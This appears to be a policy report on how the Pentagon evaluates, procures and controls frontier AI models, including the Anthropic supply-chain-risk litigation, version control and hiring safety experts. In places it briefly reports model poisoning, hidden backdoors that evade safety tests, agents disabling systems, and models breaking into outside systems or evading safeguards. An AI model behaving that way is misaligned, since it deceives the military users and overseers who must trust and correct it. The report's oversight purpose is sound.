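Intelligence analysts need a model that can handle gaps and contradictions, and Li and colleagues found serious weaknesses in both areas. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 for the quality of its plans with full information, 0.74 when the researchers removed 40 per cent of it, and 0.52 when they removed 60 per cent. When they instead replaced 40 per cent of the information with contradictory reports from seemingly credible sources, the score fell to 0.48. The models tended to pick one version and ignore the conflict.

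Alignment training could reduce this fault if trainers rewarded models for pointing out contradictions, but they would need realistic examples from intelligence work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon lacks standard, enforceable safety tests for AI, especially for open-ended uses. It proposes tests built around particular missions, with measures such as correct identifications in satellite images and resistance to poisoned data. It also recommends repeating the tests after the model enters service, since performance can drift.

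Capability tests are most useful in cyber defence, because they measure a skill that developers worry about and defenders want. A defender may need working attack code to confirm that a repair has fixed a vulnerability, and a safeguard built for the public could well block that request. The developer can relax the safeguard for verified defenders, but the agency then needs firm limits outside the model. It can give an AI agent passwords only for the machines it has to defend, keep logs that the agent cannot alter, and block access to outside networks. The agency also has to measure how often the agent disables something important while fixing something else, because a test of attacking skill would not reveal this.

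Commercial methods provide the least assurance for targeting support. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer in WARBENCH, broke the law in about 8 per cent of cases. If an officer caught 19 of every 20 violations, a violation would still get through in one case in 250. MIL-STD-882 classes that frequency as "occasional", and because an unlawful strike could kill civilians, the risk would be "high". The rate in ordinary use should be lower, because Li and colleagues built WARBENCH's scenarios around legal dilemmas, and newer models may do better. But the rate would have to fall about fourfold just to leave the highest risk category.

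The officer may not be very reliable either, since people can trust a machine too much or too little. The Federation of American Scientists cites a DARPA programme on autonomous air combat in which expert test pilots often overrode the system too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Testers therefore have to measure the officer and the model together.

Civilian harm is now explicitly part of system safety. According to *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), the 2023 amendment to MIL-STD-882 added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction for engineers to include requirements for reducing it in a system's specifications. A targeting assistant's hazard list should therefore include errors such as mistaking a hospital for a headquarters.

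### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons systems, in 2012 and last published a revision in January 2023. The revision left the core of the policy unchanged, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). Breaking Defense reported that it added ethical principles, a flowchart for approvals and a working group, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

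In NSPM-11 the White House ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, although it may have issued one internally, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to what it requires:

- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise judgement over the use of force.
- The Pentagon must rigorously verify and test both hardware and software, including in operational trials.
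- Designers must build in system safety, cybersecurity and protection against tampering.
- People must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, as AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* summarises it.

The directive does not set a maximum failure rate. It leaves the standards and metrics for testing, safety certification and reliability to the under secretary for research and engineering. That official also oversees the Pentagon's AI office, which has orders to give users new models within 30 days of their release.

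Policy analysts disagree about how much of the directive needs rewriting. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the revision will matter only if the Pentagon updates its definition of an autonomous weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest update. The current definition covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A language model that recommends targets to an officer who then orders the strike probably falls outside this definition, even if the officer approves each recommendation within seconds. The Pentagon would have to look elsewhere for safety requirements for such a tool, and MIL-STD-882 is an obvious place to start.

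## Buying models and keeping control of them

The army's tests of its convoy assistant measure how often one version of one model makes a dangerous error. If the supplier then replaces that version or withdraws the model, most of that evidence becomes useless. The terms of purchase therefore affect safety as well as cost, because they determine how much the buyer can learn about a model and how long that knowledge applies.

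### How the Pentagon buys frontier models

Most Pentagon purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs how agencies run competitions, set prices and audit suppliers. For frontier models the Pentagon has relied on prototype agreements called "other transactions", which Congress exempted from most of those rules to attract firms that don't normally sell to the military. The two sides negotiate nearly everything, including who owns the data and what the supplier must disclose. The Pentagon can move to full production without another competition if it chose the supplier by competition and the prototype works.

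This freedom could help a well-informed buyer secure early versions of a model for testing, details of its training data, or the right to keep an old version. But a buyer who doesn't know to ask for these terms could sign an agreement without any of them, and few standard clauses would fill the gaps.

The four contracts of 2025 were agreements of this kind. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, which limited what the Pentagon could spend but did not oblige it to spend that much. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award, it committed only about $2 million at the outset. It could therefore leave the agreements at little cost, and the developers had to earn any further money.

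Most military users reach the models through GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 for unclassified work, including sensitive unclassified data. Users set up hundreds of thousands of AI agents on it in its first five months, according to DefenseScoop. A shared platform lets the Pentagon add or remove a model in one place. But each agent's instructions were written with a particular model in mind, and some agents will work less well on another.

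The May 2026 agreements extended the effort to classified networks, including those that handle top secret data. The eight firms are SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle matter here mainly for their secure computing services rather than for frontier models. Nvidia makes the chips and also publishes open-weight models, which Reflection, a start-up, is trying to build too. When the Pentagon announced the agreements, it did not make clear how many of the firms already had permission to operate on classified networks.

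Software that is past the prototype stage can move to the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway, which Hegseth made the preferred route in March 2025. Programmes on this pathway are supposed to deliver something usable within a year and then keep improving it in small steps. That suits ordinary software, where testers can see which lines of code have changed. Developers of frontier models usually update a model by replacing its weights, so the Pentagon has no list of changes to check and has to test the whole model again.

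### The dispute with Anthropic

For about two years the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude under limits set by the firm. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts how that arrangement broke down. Neither side disputes most of the facts.

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and could not see what the military did with the model. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon granted the firm a Top Secret facility clearance after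 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", and on 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into all the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. In emails to the Pentagon, Amodei argued from knowledge of how the models behave and fail. He worried, among other things, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

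The Pentagon objected to needing a supplier's permission for a lawful operation. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had offered in December to consider exceptions to its limits, but officials would have had to call the firm in real time to get one. Commanders could not plan an operation that depended on such a call.

Michael's doubts grew after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports that Anthropic submitted in the Washington case linked the question to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but Michael still cited the episode as a reason to fear that the firm would disable its software.

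The talks then collapsed within days:

- 24 February: Hegseth tells Amodei that his concerns are "understandable" but gives him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's term. If Anthropic refuses, Hegseth will declare it a supply-chain risk, or else use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel it to supply Claude without limits.
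- 26 February: Amodei refuses in a public statement.
- 27 February: More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announces the designation and forbids military contractors to do any business with the firm.
- 2–4 March: Michael writes a four-page memo justifying the designation, and Hegseth signs the formal decision. On 4 March Michael emails Amodei that the two sides are "very close" to a deal.
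- 9 March: Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon has relied on two different laws.

The two courts reached opposite results:

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeal court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a procurement law that Congress enacted over worries about attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
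| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Court set the designation aside | Designation stands, by two votes to one |

### What a supplier can do to a model

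Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. Anthropic produced evidence that this was impossible, which the government did not rebut. Once Claude was on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not access it, alter it, shut it down or read users' questions. To change the model's behaviour, the firm would have had to train and deliver a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would test before approving.

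The government then shifted its argument, telling the California court that real-time access was not its "true concern" and that Anthropic might instead poison a future version. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted a similar argument. The judges reasoned that the Pentagon cannot use AI "trapped in amber", so it must keep accepting new versions whose behaviour Anthropic has shaped in training. They assumed that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny reported.

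Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the statute as covering deliberate subversion and deceit, and held that Congress did not mean it to apply to a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The majority identified a real technical risk. Anthropic's researchers had trained models with hidden harmful behaviour that standard safety tests missed, so the Pentagon's testers might fail to catch a poisoned version. But any developer could hide such behaviour in a model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Replacing Anthropic with another closed-model supplier reduces the risk only if the Pentagon has good reason to trust the replacement more. The order to field new models within 30 days of release adds to the risk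 because it gives testers less time with each version.

The Pentagon has a stronger argument that does not depend on sabotage. In a brief supporting the government, the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued that a vendor able to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk whatever its intentions. Military planners do need to know in advance what they may use a tool for. But a buyer who finds a vendor's terms unacceptable usually buys elsewhere. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

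Advocates of importing expertise took opposite sides in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the Institute for Progress, which wants more frontier expertise inside government, among Anthropic's supporters. AFPI, which published Mahmood's brief calling for much the same thing, backed the Pentagon.

### What the dispute may cost the buyer

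Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. The firm estimated that the designation and the wider ban on business with contractors could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. The Pentagon therefore has far more leverage over a developer through its influence on other customers than through what it pays.

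That leverage can win better terms, but it may also discourage candour. An agency that imports safety expertise is paying partly to hear bad news, such as a developer's judgement that its model is not ready for a certain job. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the California court that punishing Anthropic would chill professional debate among the people who understand the technology best. They have an interest in the outcome, but the incentive they describe is plausible. After this dispute, a supplier might withhold such a judgement or mention it only in a technical annex.

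The D.C. Circuit's ruling has also made other contractors uneasy. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, says the decision creates greater uncertainty for contractors (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, reports that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials warned the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

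On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Judge Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from Hegseth's broader ban, which barred contractors from dealing with the firm at all, and stops the agencies she named from carrying out the president's order. The government has not consistently treated the firm as dangerous. According to news reports that Judge Lin cited, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos in April.

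### The precedent of Project Maven

The Pentagon had lost an AI supplier over ethics before. In 2017 it started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google was one of the contractors. About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter demanding that the company leave the business of war, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

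The Pentagon found other contractors, including Palantir, and did not declare Google a security risk. Maven grew into the command system the military uses today. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, won one of the four frontier contracts that summer, and joined the classified networks in 2026. Google could return more easily because the Pentagon had not fought its departure.

The parallel is imperfect because Google gave months of notice and left a young project, whereas Anthropic wanted to stay and keep its limits on how the military used a model already built into classified work. Maven also shows that a firm's refusal may come from its staff. A contract cannot stop engineers from resigning, and they have much of the expertise that the Pentagon wants.

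### The ban on disabling or altering systems

As Nguyen summarises it, the White House's NSPM-11 calls for a contract term ensuring that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are also supposed to end contracts with firms that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology.

How much this protects an agency depends on where the model runs. Anthropic could not alter Claude on the Pentagon's systems, so the term would have added little there. If a supplier hosts the model and can change it, the term gives the agency a right to complain or cancel, but the agency has to notice the change first. It could ask the model the same questions every day and look for shifts in the answers, although this would miss small or rare changes.

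The word "materially" will also cause arguments. A supplier that discovers a new way to extract weapons designs from its model might tighten a filter and, in doing so, block some lawful military requests. The supplier would have to either leave the weakness open while it waits for approval or alter a system in use without approval. Suppliers also retire old models to free computing power for new ones, which a customer may see as disabling the model. A good contract would settle both cases in advance, with a fast procedure for emergency repairs and a minimum period of support.

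The term only partly covers a poisoned new version, because the agency knows about the version and approves it but doesn't know what the developer has trained into it. The White House also didn't settle the question that started the dispute, which was who should decide which uses of a model are acceptable.

### Several suppliers

With several models on its networks, the Pentagon can move work away from a supplier that fails, refuses or raises its prices. Kahn, the former Pentagon adviser, also thinks that users who can compare models learn how differently they behave, which should make them less inclined to trust any one model blindly.

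Switching takes time, however. In March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, and DefenseScoop later reported October as the target for moving all classified work. The Pentagon therefore allowed about seven months for a move the president had demanded, whereas a military unit that lost its model during a war would need a substitute within hours.

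Several suppliers may also make the same demand. OpenAI reports limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons much like Anthropic's, although in a form acceptable to the Pentagon. An agency also learns little from competition between suppliers about why a model fails, because every developer keeps its training methods private.

### Keeping old versions

Version control means recording exactly which model produced each answer. The agency takes a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and stores it with the test results, standing instructions and safeguard settings. A right to roll back lets the agency return to an earlier version if a new one performs poorly.

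Before switching, the army could run the convoy assistant's new model alongside the old one for 30 days, without acting on the new model's answers. At 200 routes a day, the trial would cover 6,000 routes. The old model would make about six dangerous errors, and a new model twice as dangerous would make about 12. If the army rejected any new model that made ten or more dangerous errors, it would wrongly reject one in 12 models that were as safe as the old one and accept about one in four that were twice as dangerous.

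Old requests provide a better test. If the army had saved six months of them, it could run the new model on 36,000 routes and use software to check the bridges. It would expect about 36 errors from a model as good as the old one and 72 from one twice as dangerous. If it rejected any model that made more than 50 errors, it would have a less than 2% chance of rejecting the first model and a less than 2% chance of accepting the second. A buyer should insist on owning its records of requests and answers, because it can use them to test any supplier's model.

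Rolling back is also risky, because the old version may have a weakness that enemies have since learned to exploit, and it will lack improvements that other software now relies on. If the supplier hosts the model, the army can use its right to roll back only if the supplier has kept the old version running. The army should practise rolling back occasionally, or it might discover during an emergency that the old version no longer works with its map software.

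### Making models replaceable

An agency's engineers can also build a layer between its applications and the model, so that no application connects directly to Claude or GPT. The layer accepts requests in a standard form and passes them to whichever model the agency has chosen. The agency keeps the data, passwords, logs, standing instructions and tests on its own side.

If the army kept the convoy assistant's route-finder and bridge database separate from the frontier model, it could replace the model without changing the limits on bridge loads. Testers could then concentrate on whether the new model passes on the right destination and weight.

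This design makes changing models cheaper, but not free. Instructions that work well with one model may work poorly with another. If the army has fine-tuned a model on its own examples, it can reuse the examples but must pay to train the new model on them. It must also either give up some features that only one supplier offers or accept that any application using them will be harder to move.

An agency needs its own engineers to build and maintain the layer. If it hires Palantir or a cloud company for this, it becomes less dependent on the model developer but more dependent on the contractor. Anthropic reached the Pentagon's classified networks through such an intermediary.

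### Making suppliers report faults

None of these measures obliges a developer to tell the Pentagon what it knows about its own model. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed a bill that would. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, sets out its main terms. The bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to further conditions, and give the defence secretary 180 days to write the regulations. Those companies would have to:

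- describe their security practices and who has access to a model's weights and training
- disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being told to
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery
- report serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem is material
- certify at least every 90 days that the information is still accurate and complete.

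The bill would give the Pentagon information that it cannot get by testing. Anthropic voluntarily published its account of Claude models breaking into outside systems. Under the bill, a covered supplier would have to report such behaviour to the Pentagon, whether or not it wanted the public to know.

Much depends on the definitions. A contract with a $200 million ceiling and $2 million committed could fall above or below the threshold, depending on which figure officials use. A developer that sells through a contractor might not be covered. The seven-day deadline runs from when the company decides that a problem is material, so a company that is slow to decide gets more time. The Pentagon also needs people who can understand the reports and certificates, which will otherwise go unread.

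Banks presents the bill mainly as protection against spies and insider threats, while Gillibrand presents it as a set of guardrails on powerful technology. Having both arguments may help the bill attract votes from both parties. It does not appear to have advanced since Vincent reported on it in October. Unless Congress passes it, on its own or as part of a larger bill, before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

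### Four degrees of dependence

A buyer can also reduce its dependence by changing where the model runs and who trains it. The four main arrangements run from most to least dependent:

| Arrangement | Supplier's hold over the buyer | Cost in capability | Safety knowledge the buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Can change, restrict or withdraw the model | None, as the buyer gets the newest version | How the model behaves in the buyer's own tests |
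| Closed weights in a government facility | Cannot alter the installed version, but controls new ones | Small, if the facility has enough chips and updates arrive promptly | Full records of use, plus a look inside the model if the contract allows |
| Adapted open-weight model | None over the downloaded version, though the developer may stop publishing new ones | Several months behind the frontier in some skills | How the model works inside and how retraining changes it |
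| In-house training | None | Very large for general models, possibly none for narrow tasks | Everything, including the data and the failed attempts |

OpenAI's cloud-only agreement for classified work is a hosted arrangement, so the Pentagon gets the latest model and help from people who know it well. But if the convoy assistant misread a map symbol, the army could only report the fault and wait for OpenAI to fix it.

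Claude Gov was closer to the arrangement with closed weights in a government facility, since Anthropic handed over a model that it could no longer access or change. The army could test such a model on thousands of maps without telling the supplier and find out which symbols it misread, but it would still need the supplier to fix the errors. The supplier also takes a risk, because anyone who stole the weights from the facility would have its most valuable product.

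The limits a supplier sets on use are separate from the Pentagon's technical dependence on that supplier. Anthropic insisted on limits in its contract but had almost no technical leverage over the Pentagon, while OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and kept much more leverage. If the Pentagon's main fear is that a supplier will interfere with a working system, OpenAI's arrangement should worry it more.

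With an open-weight model, the army could retrain the assistant on its own maps and study the model's inner workings to check whether the repair had worked. Nobody could take the model away. But the army would have to do without the developer's help and provide its own safeguards, because anyone who can retrain a model can remove the built-in ones. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and a hidden backdoor is hard to rule out even with access to the weights. Michael said in May that the Pentagon had begun bringing in open-source models alongside the closed ones.

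The army could trace a misread symbol back to a gap in the training data only if it trained the model itself. Few ministries could afford the computing power to train a frontier model. But a route-finder or a program that reads map symbols is far smaller, and the army may be better at training one than any general supplier because it has the maps.

Many agencies will want both hosted models and models they hold themselves. The Pentagon can reasonably use hosted models for memos, where the newest model helps and an interruption is only a nuisance. For work that must continue during a war, it needs a model that it holds itself. An open-weight model would be useful even if it were never the best available, because the Pentagon could keep it in reserve and its own staff could use it to learn how models fail.

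### France and Britain

France can buy from a domestic developer. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris firm that publishes the weights of many of its models. The armed forces and several public research bodies can use Mistral's models and services, which are meant to run on infrastructure under French control. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, manages the agreement, so some of the knowledge should stay within the state.

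France gives up some capability in return, since Mistral's models have generally trailed the best American ones. For some tasks, though, a slightly weaker model that the army can adapt may be more useful than a stronger one it can only rent. France is still not fully independent, because Mistral trains its models largely on Nvidia's chips. France may also end up with one national supplier that is too important to drop, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

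Britain has no frontier developer of its own, although Google DeepMind, which is American-owned, has its headquarters in London. The Ministry of Defence has relied on American suppliers, and in September 2025 it announced a £400 million cloud contract with Google and a wider partnership with Palantir. The ministry can protect itself against a sudden shutdown by insisting that its data stay in Britain and that systems run on computers the supplier cannot reach, but it would still need the supplier for new models.

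Britain also depends on the supplier's government. The Trump administration's restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable showed that the US government can decide which models an ally gets, whatever the developer has promised. A contract with the developer offers little protection against such restrictions. An open-weight model already stored in Britain offers more, and so would a treaty or a second supplier in another country.

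Britain has less control over its suppliers than France does, but it knows more about the models it buys because AISI can judge a frontier model about as well as anyone outside the firms. For a state with neither a developer nor a testing institute, the institute would probably be cheaper to build. AISI costs less than $100 million a year, and the findings of such an institute would help a defence ministry choose between American, French and open-weight models.

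## Hiring and borrowing experts

An army that keeps an AI convoy assistant's weights on its own computers still needs people who can work out why the model misreads a map. It can hire specialists or borrow them from another employer. Both are difficult in the United States, where federal rules cap what most agencies can pay and a high-level security clearance can take a year. The people who know a model best also often own shares in the company that made it, which can create a conflict of interest.

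### What a team of 50 would cost

A team of 50 would cost about $17.5 million a year at the Institute for Progress's rate of about $350,000 a person, which covers a salary at the top of the ordinary federal scale plus overheads. The Pentagon's two-year contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, enough to fund such a team for more than 11 years.

The figures for the firms below are minimums, because Mahmood's median for their software engineers is above $500,000:

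| | Top of the federal scale | Median at AI firms |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for one person | $195,200 | $500,000 |
| Pay for 50 | $9.8 million | $25 million |
| Pay and overheads for 50 | $17.5 million | $33 million to $45 million |

The lower total for the firms assumes that overheads stay at about $156,000 a person, and the higher one assumes that they rise in line with pay. Matching the median would cost an extra $15 million to $27 million a year. The Pentagon could easily afford that, but pay rules mostly prevent it. Agencies can add bonuses of up to half an employee's salary with approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, but total pay normally cannot exceed $250,600, half the firms' median.

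The Pentagon has more freedom to hire experts than most agencies. According to Mahmood, a 2003 law lets the defence secretary hire a limited number of "Highly Qualified Experts" outside the usual hiring rules and pay them above the usual range. He proposes giving other agencies a similar power to hire up to 20 AI experts each. Such reforms would not let agencies outbid companies for the most famous researchers, since Meta has reportedly offered pay packages worth as much as $1.5 billion. But an agency can test models without most of those researchers.

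### Five ways into government

The Institute for Law & AI compared the legal routes by which an agency can bring in outside AI specialists for short periods. Five matter most:

| Route | Whom it can bring in | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange assignment | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | The agency and the home employer agree a split | Excludes for-profit firms |
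| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | The agency, up to a base rate of about $163,000 a year in 2025, unless the expert waives pay | Cannot cover work that regular staff do |
| Schedule A appointment | Depends on the category, but usually anyone | The agency, on the ordinary federal scale | The fastest category allows only 60 days a year |
| Special government employee (a status added to another route) | People who will serve no more than 130 days a year | The agency, and the home employer may keep paying too | The main conflict-of-interest laws still apply |
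| Contractor on retainer | Employees of a company under contract | The agency, for hours worked | Contractors cannot take decisions for the government |

Exchange assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act suit researchers from organisations such as METR or Redwood Research. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the parties can extend it once, to a maximum of four. The home employer can keep paying the salary, so the agency may get an expert for free. But the employer can end the assignment at any time, and would be most tempted to in an emergency, when it needed its experts too.

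The exclusion of for-profit firms shuts out most frontier developers, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. OpenAI's position is unclear because it has both non-profit and commercial parts. The Pentagon can still borrow employees of commercial firms through a separate Public-Private Talent Exchange, which Congress created for it in the defence act for 2017. The exclusion therefore hurts civilian bodies such as CAISI more than it hurts the armed forces.

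Agencies can appoint experts and consultants from any employer, and an expert who waives government pay can keep a salary from a firm. However, the expert cannot do work that the agency's regular employees already do, or cover staff shortages. Oddly, this means an army with no model testers could appoint an outsider to test the convoy assistant, while an army with five overworked testers might have to show that the outsider would do different work.

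Schedule A is a list of job categories that OPM exempts from competitive hiring. One category, for a "critical hiring need", might let an agency appoint someone within days. The appointment lasts 30 days, and the agency can renew it once. That is too short to clear a newcomer for secret work, so the category mainly helps agencies hire people who already have clearances. Other categories cover university staff for up to 130 working days a year and industry exchange programmes for up to four years. OPM can add a category for AI specialists without asking Congress, but it cannot set their pay as freely as Congress could.

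Agencies can also keep contractors on standby. The government vets the specialists in advance, and they continue in their normal jobs and bill only for the hours they serve. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, already signs such contracts before hurricanes and floods. An agency can usually order work within weeks under an existing umbrella contract, whereas setting up a new one takes months. Small Wars Journal describes a related arrangement at the NSA, where cleared specialists from Anthropic help evaluate commercial models and make them more secure.

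Contractors can advise officials, but federal rules require the agency to have enough expertise of its own to judge the advice and develop alternatives. An agency with no model specialists therefore could not properly use contractors on retainer, however good they were.

### Clearances

Even these quicker routes typically take three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least another six months, and often a year or longer. If the agency starts vetting only after hiring a specialist, that person will wait roughly nine to 18 months before seeing a classified log.

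Models change a great deal in the nine to 18 months it takes to clear a specialist. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. At that rate, time horizons would double 2.5 to five times before the clearance came through. If the best models could manage one-hour tasks when the specialist applied, their successors could manage tasks of about six to 32 hours by the end of the wait.

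Some of a specialist's knowledge would go out of date faster than the rest during the wait for clearance. METR mostly measures software tasks, and the statistical methods for testing a convoy assistant will be the same next year. But someone who learnt to find faults in models that answer single questions might arrive to examine agents that work unattended for days. A researcher who stays at a developer until the clearance arrives will keep up with new techniques, while one who has already resigned may not.

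Agencies could cut the wait to between six and 12 months, or 1.7 to 3.3 doublings, by starting to vet people while they are still hiring them. Interim clearances, which let people begin work after a first check, can save several months, although some agencies restrict them so heavily that the holder can do little. Vetting people before the agency needs them is better still, and cheap. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing a team of 50 would cost about $250,000, less than 2 per cent of the team's annual budget.

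Clearance delays matter most for short tours. A specialist who joins for two years and waits six to 12 months for a clearance spends a quarter to half of the tour without full access.

Many good candidates cannot get a clearance because they are not US citizens. In 2022, non-citizens received 59 per cent of the AI-related doctorates that American institutions awarded. One Schedule A category lets agencies hire non-citizens when no qualified citizen is available, and the government can sometimes give a non-citizen limited access to classified material. It is simpler to have non-citizens work on unclassified examples and leave the real routes to cleared colleagues.

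Drug rules exclude some citizens too. An applicant who has used marijuana in the past year will often fail, even where state law allows it, and agencies differ in how they treat older use. The Institute for Law & AI heard from several experts that these rules put off people in Silicon Valley in particular. It suggests shorter look-back periods, or waivers for people with rare skills who pose little risk.

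### Shares and loyalties

AI firms often pay their staff partly in shares, share options or promises of shares. Federal ethics officials treat these as a possible conflict of interest from the day an employee receives them, even if the employee cannot sell them for years. A specialist who joins the government permanently may have to give most of them up, and few people would do that for three weeks of emergency work.

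Special government employees, who serve no more than 130 days a year, can keep an outside salary, which removes part of the problem. But they still commit a crime if they take a substantial part in a matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. A researcher still on OpenAI's payroll therefore could not assess OpenAI's models for a Pentagon contract without a waiver.

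Some restrictions also outlast the job. A former official can never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter, such as a particular contract, that they worked on substantially while in government. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's lawyers read this cautiously and tell returning staff to stay off the same matter altogether. A researcher might reasonably hesitate to accept a lifelong restriction for a few days of public service.

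The rules guard against a real danger. Suppose a specialist owns $1 million of shares in a developer worth $500 billion. If the developer won a new $200 million contract, and all of it were profit, the specialist's shares would gain about $400. If the government announced that the developer's models were unsafe for military work, and the company's value fell by 5 per cent, the specialist would lose $50,000. The specialist therefore has a much stronger financial incentive to hide bad news than to help the developer win a contract.

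Selling the shares would not remove every source of bias. Recruits may hope to return to the firm, have friends there, or share its ideas about what a good test looks like. AISI's record is mildly reassuring, since it has found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models while employing recruits from the firms. But the evidence comes from the developers' own safety documents, which may not include everything AISI found.

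The Institute for Law & AI suggests several safeguards:

- barriers that keep recruits away from information and decisions in which their employers have a stake
- limits on how long a firm's employee can serve
- reports to Congress whenever an agency borrows staff from firms
- a ban on borrowed staff making policy or writing regulations.

It argues that emergency work carries less risk of undue influence than a normal posting, because it is short and mostly technical. That is convincing for a specialist repairing a broken system, but less so for one testing products, whose technical verdict can decide which model the army buys. A recruit from one developer also has a reason to judge its rivals harshly, so keeping recruits away from their own employer's model does not fully solve the problem.

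For the convoy assistant, the army could remove the models' names before anyone looked at the results, and use software to check the routes against the bridge database. A recruit would then find it hard to favour a former employer's model. Removing names would work less well for written answers, because an experienced researcher may recognise that model by its style.

### What governments have tried

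Britain's AISI has had the most success recruiting from the firms. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI and, according to Transformer, advises the prime minister on AI. AISI has also recruited from the secret services. In September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, as interim director.

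AISI did this without matching the firms' pay. Its 2025 job advertisements offered technical staff £65,000 to £145,000. The top of that range is about $195,000, almost exactly the American cap. Mahmood observes that many leading AI researchers choose an employer for its mission and start-up atmosphere. AISI can offer both, along with early access to new models. Its example suggests that an American testing body could recruit good people on government pay if the work were attractive and the job secure.

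The United States has sought more people with a broader range of skills. OPM launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to place 1,000 engineers and other specialists in federal agencies for one or two years. Fortune (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Palantir among the companies working with the programme. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in its first month. By mid-November 2026, 11 months after the launch, about 500 engineers had started work, half the target, according to *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026).

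Agencies pay the fellows' salaries. Mahmood wants Congress to cover a third of this cost with $50 million, or $50,000 a fellow, which implies salaries of about $150,000.

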